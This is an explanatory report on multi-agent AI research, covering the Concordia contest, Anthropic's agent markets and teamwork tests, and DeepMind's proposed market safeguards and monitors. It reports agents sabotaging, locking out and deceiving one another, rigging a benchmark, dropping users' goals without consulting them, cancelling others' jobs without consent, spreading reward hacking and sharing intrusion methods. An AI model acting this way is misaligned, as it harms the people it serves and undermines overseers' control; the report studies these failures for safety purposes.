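Each agent has a memory that includes a life story. The agent receives a written description of what is happening and writes what it will try to do. Another language model, the game master, determines what happens and describes what each agent observes. The name comes from the storyteller in games such as Dungeons & Dragons. According to *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), the game master can also keep records, such as how much money each agent has, and stop an agent from spending more than it has.

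Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a Concordia contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The results appear in a paper by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. There were five settings:

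- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Friends with different tastes choose a pub.
- Workers decide whether to strike against a boss who cuts wages.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Every team had to use the same small Google model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that nobody could win by paying for a better one. The teams designed the surrounding code, which managed the model's memory and guided its reasoning. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

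The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1). The scale measures how well agents did, not how often they chose to cooperate. Only five entries clearly beat a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Agents had particular trouble in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

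These numbers are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and its output sometimes made no sense. Several participants also said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

An agent's ranking depended heavily on the other players. The organisers ranked the six agents in the final by Elo, a rating system best known from chess, and the agent that had led the first round came last, behind even the rational agent. The winner had come fourth in the first round. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the others while keeping its own expected profit in mind. Other ways of combining the same first-round results placed the winner anywhere from second to thirteenth. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, one aim of the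 contest was to establish consensus on how to measure cooperation, and these results show that consensus was still far off.

Some teams again tried to treat copies of their own agent differently from strangers. One entry was built to detect clones and cooperate with them, and another, called Sherlock, looked for potential colluders. This time the approach didn't work, and the two entries finished 20th and 23rd in the first round.

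### Do simulated societies behave like real ones?

Researchers can use Concordia to study how AI agents treat one another, or to learn how people would react to something like a new product or a wage cut. In the first case, the simulation places the actual agents being studied in invented surroundings. In the second, the agents stand in for people, so someone has to check that they behave like people. The 2023 paper lists both kinds of use, including simulated studies of a product's users.

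The contest doesn't provide that check, because no people acted in its simulations. Its simulated workers may strike for reasons that would never move a real worker, or fail to strike when real workers would. All the contestants' agents ran on one model, so despite their different life stories, their underlying tendencies probably varied much less than those of real villagers or merchants. Contestants also complained that agents often said one thing and did another. A person who promises to join a strike and then goes to work usually has a motive, but a small model may have lost track of the conversation.

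The game master is another source of error. In the contest, one language model acted as game master and decided what happened, and a scoring model turned the outcome into points. Smith and colleagues report results with only one underlying model, so their results don't show how much the scores would change with a different game master. Some evidence suggests they would change, since participants reported that the organisers switched the evaluation model partway through the contest and that this disrupted their comparisons between versions of their agents.

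The risk should be greater when the game master has to judge something like whether a speech has won over the village elders, because it may rate a fluent speech too highly. The risk should be lower when the result is a number that a program can check, such as a price. Researchers can also build the game master in different ways. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), which studied whether Concordia's agents can reason about one another's minds, had agents pick their actions from multiple-choice lists and added a component to work out whether each action affected anyone else. An agent could well behave differently there than in the contest, where it could write anything.

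Language models can also judge agents too leniently. In one haggling game, an agent playing a fruit seller named Maeve Parsnipvale told a customer that she had paid two coins for each of her bruised apples. She then offered them for one and a half coins, and later for one and a quarter. If what she said was true, she was selling at a loss. The model that summarised her performance praised her patience and adaptability and called the result a pragmatic agreement. The summary didn't affect her score, but it shows that a model can mistake giving in for cooperating.

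It is even less certain that good behaviour in these games predicts good behaviour in deployment. Neither contest compared agents' scores with their conduct in a real job. Even within the games, skill often failed to carry over from one Melting Pot substrate to another or from Concordia's practice scenarios to its final ones, and moving from a simulated fruit market to a real purchasing department is a much bigger change. Smith and colleagues could predict most agents' scores better than chance from the demands of a scenario, but for some agents their predictions were worse than guessing the agent's average.

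A bad result may therefore be more useful than a good one, because an agent that behaves well may just not have been in a situation that tempted it to behave badly. If an agent eliminates strangers to take their land, its developer should look for the same strategy elsewhere. Experiments in which agents trade real goods are less artificial, but they are harder to repeat.

### Who else uses these tests?

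Most known users outside Google DeepMind are academics. The Concordia contestants came largely from universities, although employees of Bancolombia, a Colombian bank, entered with researchers from the Universidad de los Andes and finished ninth in the first round. Melting Pot has also led to other research tools, including *marl-jax* (2023), a training toolkit that supports it. *SocialJax*, by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), offers a faster set of social dilemmas because training agents in older environments takes so much computing power. Most of the team works at King's College London, but Leibo is a co-author.

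Researchers don't always use Melting Pot for its intended purpose. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate, trained and tested them on four of its games but left out the scenarios with strangers. It also gave all the agents one shared reward, the sum of everyone's points. That suited a study of teamwork, but it removes the social dilemma because no agent can gain at another's expense. Counting the papers that use Melting Pot would therefore overstate how many researchers test cooperation between agents with different interests.

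Rival AI companies have had some contact with this work. Akbir Khan, who co-wrote the 2023 contest report, gave Anthropic as his affiliation. But Anderson found no use of Melting Pot or Concordia when he reviewed the companies' system cards.

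## What happens when language-model agents trade and share resources?

Language-model agents can already buy and sell on people's behalf, but people with a weaker model get worse prices. When agents that serve different people share a budget or a calendar, the group usually does worse than if one agent had served everyone. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tested its agents in simulations, as Google DeepMind has, and has also had them trade real belongings for real money.

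The forerunner of these experiments was Project Vend (2025), in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude refused orders for harmful items but was a poor shopkeeper. For example, it passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claude's customers were human, whereas the later experiments had agents on both sides of the deal.

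### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Each volunteer talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging program, and couldn't consult the employees they represented. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

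The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They had little information about their owners, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Still, 46% of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for a service like this.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus market took effect, and participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

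| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference. By the usual threshold of 0.05, Opus agents made more deals and got better prices, but the other two differences could be due to chance. The price differences are large relative to the median item price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

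Anthropic can attribute these differences to the model because it assigned models at random. If employees had chosen their own models, those with the most desirable belongings might have preferred Opus, and their good results could have come from either the belongings or the model. Anthropic also compared the same people's results across the two mixed markets, which removes the influence of anything about a person that stayed the same, such as their belongings and instructions.

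The evidence on prices is a little weaker than the evidence on the number of deals. Models were randomly assigned, but the completed deals weren't a random sample, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. The price difference is also only a relative advantage. The buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68, so giving everyone Opus wouldn't make everyone richer by that amount.

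The sample also limits the findings. The volunteers worked for an AI company, were spending its money and knew that they would meet the other traders. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within this group, but the advantage of a better model could be larger or smaller among strangers or among businesses trying to exploit each other's agents.

Participants with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal and either end meant that one side had lost out. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, complaints in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets, which avoids this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their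 Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The study therefore provides good evidence that Haiku's users got worse deals, but weaker evidence that they couldn't tell.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, which accounted for almost all of the difference. Participants chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not randomized.

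### Project Swap

Anthropic addressed that weakness in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about their taste in reading. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

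To check how well the agents understood participants' preferences, Anthropic also had participants rank ten books. Agents put pairs of books in the same order as their owners 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but says the agents' limited knowledge of their owners' preferences harmed the results more than poor trading did.

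凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Financial Times* story, adds that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one, though their owners hadn't necessarily agreed to this. The same report says that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while still reaching a fair outcome. The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other side.

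### Agents in a shared workplace

The August 2026 report that described the price-fixing sellers also describes a test of shared work, in which Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes and then abandoned most of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

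In another test, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Copies of one model are prone to this kind of shared misjudgement.

Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

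*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a study published by Apple, found that teams of agents had more trouble using their expert's knowledge than identifying the expert, because they tended to average expert and non-expert opinions. But this averaging also made it harder for a hostile agent to mislead them. Making agents more trusting would therefore help them use expert knowledge but also make them easier to mislead.

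The most serious failures came from conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some an agent had first locked the others out.

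Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The truce ended the sabotage, but the losing agents gave up on what two of the three users had asked for, without consulting them.

These results come from copies of Claude in situations that Anthropic designed to cause trouble. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, since they will run on different models and have different information.

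### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what a group loses when each person has a separate agent. Lampinen works at Anthropic, and the other two did the research through the company's fellowship program. The three researchers built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The single agent did better in all four settings. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

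| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | An extra agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value |
| A queue for software fixes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority and dropping the last fix |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter instructions on booking urgent patients |
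| A group order or booking | About twice the team's success rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. A leader helped because it was then someone's job to decide which work mattered most. With the software queue, agents didn't need a leader as long as they knew the priorities.

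In the clinic, booking an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment, and agents often offered a later date or other advice instead. Missing information was only part of the problem. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book the patient in time. With stricter instructions, the team succeeded 95.3% of the time. This was better than the single agent, but the single agent had not received those instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better when both get the same instructions.

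Letting agents message one another could even be harmful. Opus 5's clinic teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). They could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information.

In the group orders, one user would make a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. Without any changes, 45.5% of the Opus 5 reruns respected the request. Putting a leader in charge of checkout raised this only to 47.4%, while making the agent read its messages first raised it to 73.1%. Much of the failure therefore came from the messaging software rather than from unwillingness to cooperate.

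A single agent serving everyone is a useful comparison but not always a realistic alternative. Two companies negotiating over a delivery date, for example, won't want one agent to know both sides' limits. Language models also helped write the scenarios, and the users were simulated, so the percentages don't measure how often real groups would have these problems.

Clear responsibility also helped in *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026), a study of ethical standards that followed up the earlier finding that teams of agents behave worse than single agents. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole project and more likely to explain problems away. Making one agent responsible for safety helped, as did a written safety specification from the agent coordinating the team. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The gap between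 teams and single agents was not consistently smaller for more capable models, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Microsoft had already built a simulated market with agents acting for both buyers and sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that the best models could get good results for people under ideal conditions, but results got worse as the market grew. Some agents fell for manipulation, and some favoured offers that arrived quickly over better ones. Microsoft's market was easier to enlarge and repeat than Project Deal, but its bad purchases didn't affect real people.

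Cheating can also spread between agents. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on a task when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

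A small test by a software writer had a different result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) hid an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through a team's rules for accepting work, not through the code itself. But Vaid also found that rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, which fits poorly with that explanation. It may matter more whether an agent sees a teammate cheat or only finds the result in old code. Mawer tested one product on one cheat, which is enough reason to study that difference but not to dismiss Vaid's findings.

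Agents may also treat copies of themselves better than other agents. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models from five companies showed consideration for other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most, and it and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both favoured models from their own family. Such consideration could help agents work better with others, but it could also make them more likely to help a misbehaving agent from their own family.

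Some of the evidence on OpenAI's agents comes from a real incident. According to Anderson, the agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into computer systems, which helped other agents carry out an attack.

### Safety research or product research?

Frontier AI companies sell the multi-agent systems they study. In February 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 let customers run teams of agents on large projects, and suggested that this could threaten established software vendors. Paliskara and colleagues list other products, including one from OpenAI, in which different people's agents already share a workspace or an order. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that the company's work on coordination between agents will influence how it designs human oversight of them.

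*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Its title combines the aims of safety and scaling. A company that wants more results like this needs agents that don't abandon one another's work or fight over files, whether or not it cares about safety.

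The two aims conflict when bad behaviour raises the group's score. In the tests with a shared computing budget, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that trained its agents only to raise the group's score could encourage them to override people. Paliskara and colleagues detected the problem because they counted interference separately from the score.

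Project Deal's main result is similarly both a warning about inequality and a good advertisement for the more expensive model. A company could respond by telling customers when the other side has a stronger agent, or by selling them an upgrade. Only the upgrade brings in money, and neither side keeps the advantage if both buy it.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of their test scenarios, which could let outsiders check more of this work. But running all 74 once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies charge for. Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers can't yet afford such experiments, which leaves much of the testing to the companies that sell the agents.

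## What does Google DeepMind propose for a world of many agents?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed rules, in two papers, for a world where millions of agents belong to different people and run on different companies' models. Nobody would be able to stop all trading among those agents, whereas Anthropic ran every agent in its office market and could have stopped the trading at any time. Both papers treat safety largely as a matter of designing and policing a market, and neither reports an experiment.

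### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Joel Leibo, who led the first work on Melting Pot, is a co-author. The paper sorts these economies by whether someone designed them or they arose on their own, and by their permeability, which is how easily trouble can spread between them and the human economy. A simulated market with play money has very little permeability, while a market where shopping agents use their owners' credit cards has a lot.

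Unless something changes, the DeepMind researchers expect an agent economy that nobody designed and that is highly permeable, meaning that agents would take part directly in the ordinary economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers have blamed on automated trading programs. They also point out that no single company controls permeability. A company that kept its agents out of the ordinary economy while its rivals' agents could buy anything would probably lose customers.

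One barrier they suggest is a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would not immediately empty anyone's bank account. The currency could also make bargaining fairer. Suppose two people's agents want the same hotel room. One agent could give up the room in return for agent currency, then spend it on something its owner cares about more. If everyone started with the same amount, rich users couldn't simply outbid poor ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if nobody would swap what they got for what someone else got.

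Tomašev and colleagues accept that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid better, as the stronger model later did in Project Deal. People without agents would also need another way to have their wishes counted.

### Could general intelligence arrive in pieces?

The second paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one company will build AGI as a single system, which it can then test before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that it may instead emerge from a network of more limited agents. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their argument goes roughly like this:

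1. No single AI system has all the skills that general intelligence requires, but different agents have different skills.
2. Agents can combine their skills to do tasks that none of them could do alone.
3. Specialised agents are cheaper than a top model for most tasks, so businesses will use many of them.
4. Common technical standards will let agents find and hire one another easily.
5. Therefore, general intelligence may first appear in a network, where tests of individual agents would miss it.

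The paper's claim that single systems have large gaps in their abilities has held up least well. It cites as evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make odd mistakes, but as the gaps shrink, a network of agents has less time to reach general intelligence before a single system does.

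It is easier to show that agents can pool their skills. In the paper's example, one agent searches for market news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third runs the calculations and a fourth combines everything into a financial report. But Anthropic's tests of teams showed that a group may not use the skills its members have. The best evidence for powerful groups is the Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. However, one researcher directed those agents, and the hypothesis is mainly about networks that form without anyone planning them.

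The economic premise may fail if a general model becomes so cheap that the saving from hiring a specialist doesn't justify the effort of finding and checking one. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper, but a slight saving is a weak reason to build an economy around them. Many specialists could also be the same general model with different tools, in which case the most general system in the network would still be a single model.

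The premise about standards has the most support. Google's Agent2Agent protocol already lets agents built by different companies communicate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. But a business that can connect to a stranger's agent may still have no good reason to trust it. The paper says that if agents remain costly to deploy, the network will stay sparse and any general intelligence will come later.

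Even if all the premises hold, it would be hard to tell when the conclusion had come true. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, but they don't say how wide. They would also count a network that hires people for narrow jobs, though in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals.

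A patchwork AGI is possible, but the argument gives little reason to think it more likely than a single general system. The paper claims only that the possibility deserves serious attention, and most of its safety proposals don't depend on a patchwork AGI emerging. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis, points out that a single AGI would also have to deal with weaker agents, institutions and people. A crowd of quite limited agents could also crash a market without amounting to an AGI.

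### The proposed safeguards

The paper's plan has four layers: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. If one layer fails, another is meant to catch the problem. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the trading agents and the AI systems that supervise them all run on the same model, the same trick might fool them all.

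Agents would trade in a closed or partly closed market, away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside information through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they had any effect outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this creates a "leakage problem". A completely sealed market would be safest, but its agents couldn't do tasks such as booking flights. They also worry that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people doing the checks.

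Inside the market, rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds new, verified information. A tiny charge on each interaction would discourage spam. Careless agents could undercut careful ones, which may be slower and cost more to run, so the market would certify safe agents and try to get buyers to pay extra for them. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

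An agent needs a lasting identity to build a reputation, so each agent would have an unforgeable digital ID in a central directory, tied to its owner's legal identity. A marketplace could sign a certificate that an agent had completed its past sales honestly, and a buyer who trusted the marketplace could check the signature. An agent that broke the rules would lose its credentials. But software is easy to copy and alter, and it isn't obvious whether a copy with new instructions should inherit the original's reputation. Tying each agent to a legal owner helps, because the owner can't take on a new identity as easily as an agent can.

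The market would keep a permanent log of what agents did and why, for use in audits. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who changed an old record would leave a visible mismatch. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. Collusion would be harder to find this way. For example, each public listing by Anthropic's price-fixing sellers would look normal in a log. The paper therefore also proposes searching for suspicious patterns across many transactions.

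Human overseers would handle only the hardest cases. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes AI monitors that watch all trading and pass anything suspicious to a second automated system, which can freeze accounts while it collects evidence. Human experts would then decide the cases that are new, complicated or especially important. The later paper adds that the overseers should come from several independent bodies and that some alarm thresholds should be secret, since agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them.

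All this requires central infrastructure, and whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger but don't have a worked-out solution. Outside the market, they suggest that courts could hold a group of agents liable as a single body, as they do with a company, and that insurers could charge riskier agents more.

### A run on generators

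A circuit breaker is a rule that slows or stops trading when activity passes a set limit. The paper describes the steps in general terms, and an example with made-up numbers shows how they might work.

Suppose an online market has 3,000 portable generators in stock, and a false storm warning appears on a weather site. Fifty shopping agents each order a generator in the first minute. Other agents see the stock falling and order before it runs out, so the number of orders doubles every minute. If the market receives more than 150 orders in a minute, it accepts at most 100 a minute from then on. If orders keep rising after that, it stops selling generators.

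| Minute | Orders arriving | Stock left without a breaker | Stock left with a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,950 | 2,950 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| 3 | 200 | 2,650 | 2,650 |
| 4 | 400 | 2,250 | 2,550 (orders limited) |
| 5 | 800 | 1,450 | 2,550 (sales paused) |
| 6 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,550 (sales paused) |

Without the breaker, the generators sell out in the sixth minute, before most owners know that their agents have ordered one. With it, 2,550 are left when sales stop. The pause automatically alerts the overseers, who use the log to trace the rush to the false warning. They correct the warning and reopen the market.

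No agent in this example is malicious or unreasonable. Each is right that the generators are about to run out, so better safety training for each agent might not prevent the rush. But if the storm were real, the breaker's pause would keep generators from people who needed them. The agents could also move to a market without a breaker, and agents that expected a pause would have a reason to order even sooner.

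### What exists so far

Some parts of the proposed system already exist. Companies use the communication protocols, and the methods for signing certificates and securing logs are well known. Other researchers have proposed early designs for agent auctions. But there is no sign that Google DeepMind has built the whole system or tested whether its layers work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* says that many of its measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice". Project Deal showed that agents can run a small market, but it didn't test these safeguards.

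Tomašev and colleagues had already recommended supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university campus's electricity or allocate water in a farming district. Such trials could show whether a circuit breaker trips too often, or whether agents can easily evade the reputation system by opening new accounts.

### The call for outside research

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners invited researchers to apply for grants worth up to $10 million in total. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. It has four priority areas:

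- realistic testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the science of agent networks, including how new abilities emerge in groups and how networks fail;
- the infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitments between agents;
- ways to monitor and control large groups of agents after release.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of three papers that inspired the call. Grants run for one or two years and are either up to $300,000 or from $300,000 to $1 million, so the full sum would pay for ten of the largest. Companies can take part but can't lead a project.

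The more detailed research agenda still lists circuit breakers as a research topic, but it is stricter than the two papers in some respects. It excludes solutions that need one privileged overseer for every agent, and proposals that apply blockchain identities or human reputation systems to agents without dealing with problems such as copying. It also excludes work on simple games unless researchers can credibly extend the results to advanced agents in realistic conditions, which would probably rule out many studies using Melting Pot.

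Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders promised to announce the awards in autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced them on its blog by late October, and there seems to be no public list of winners as of early December.

The multi-agent call offers up to $10 million, which is a lot for this subject but not for Google. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for many kinds of safety research, has given out little more than that since late 2023, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies. Google.org alone gave $36 million to 17 organisations using AI for science in October 2026, as Johnson (2026) reports in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*. A single safety non-profit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's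 funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The money for the multi-agent call comes from several funders, and the announcements don't specify how much Google DeepMind contributes.

### Commitment or delegation?

The call can be read as a sign of commitment. Google DeepMind's own researchers wrote one of the papers behind it, and outsiders are better placed than any one company to test how rival companies' agents behave together. The company says that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone", which is true because none of them controls the whole market. Independent researchers may also be more willing to publish results that embarrass a company.

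The funding call can also be read as a way of leaving the subject to others. Google DeepMind's main safety plan sets aside harms that no single developer could have prevented, and the call offers outsiders a modest sum to study some of them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, applicants have to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. That is a sensible rule for charitable money, but it means that the funders expect companies to leave some of this work undone. The call's agenda also excludes unequal access to capable agents, one of the main concerns the company's researchers raised in *Virtual Agent Economies*.

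The evidence fits a real but limited commitment. Google DeepMind had its own staff write these papers and build Concordia. But neither the papers nor the call commits Google to putting safeguards into its products, which would cost much more than funding research on them. The call also asks for ways to use data from real deployments to make testbeds more realistic. Companies hold most of that data, and the published terms offer researchers money but don't promise them access to the data.

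## Can a language model help people who disagree find common ground?

Language models can write statements that most members of a small, divided group will accept, and people somewhat prefer these statements to ones written by amateur human mediators. Google DeepMind showed this in experiments with several thousand people in the UK. In this approach, called AI-mediated deliberation, the AI is a go-between for people, unlike the agents in Melting Pot and Concordia. Critics object that the participants never talk to one another.

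### The first system

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) asked groups of four or five people to write short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla used the opinions to draft 16 possible consensus statements. A second model, called a reward model, used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft. The system then showed the group the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

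Choosing the statement with the highest average rating can favour one that somebody hates. Suppose five people rate their agreement with two drafts from 1 to 7. Draft A gets 7 from four people and 1 from the fifth, an average of 5.8, while draft B gets 5 from everybody. Averaging picks A, but a rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, picks B. Bakker and colleagues built a formula that they could set to either rule or anywhere between, but the setting made no reliable difference to how people rated the resulting statements. Statements chosen by averaging already did well with the strongest dissenters.

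Participants usually preferred the system's statements to those of a language model without the special training. They also preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time. That comparison is easy to win, since the people who wrote the opinions weren't trying to find agreement. The system's results on divisive questions are more impressive. About half of the questions divided the group, and for 41% of these, the system produced at least one statement that everyone agreed with to some degree.

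The model used what the group had written rather than producing pleasant generalities that anybody would accept. The researchers tested this by secretly leaving some people's opinions out. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

In one example, two of three participants were mostly content with road speed limits, and the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement near schools, and proposed teaching people how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It included some of the third person's reasons but left out the proposal to lower the limits. Bakker and colleagues warned that somebody could present such a consensus as unanimous and use it to justify a decision that part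 of the group opposed.

### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind's improved system takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons freely. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

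1. About five participants each write an opinion in private.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's choice.
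6. Each participant criticises that statement in private. The model drafts revised statements, which go through the same two votes.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

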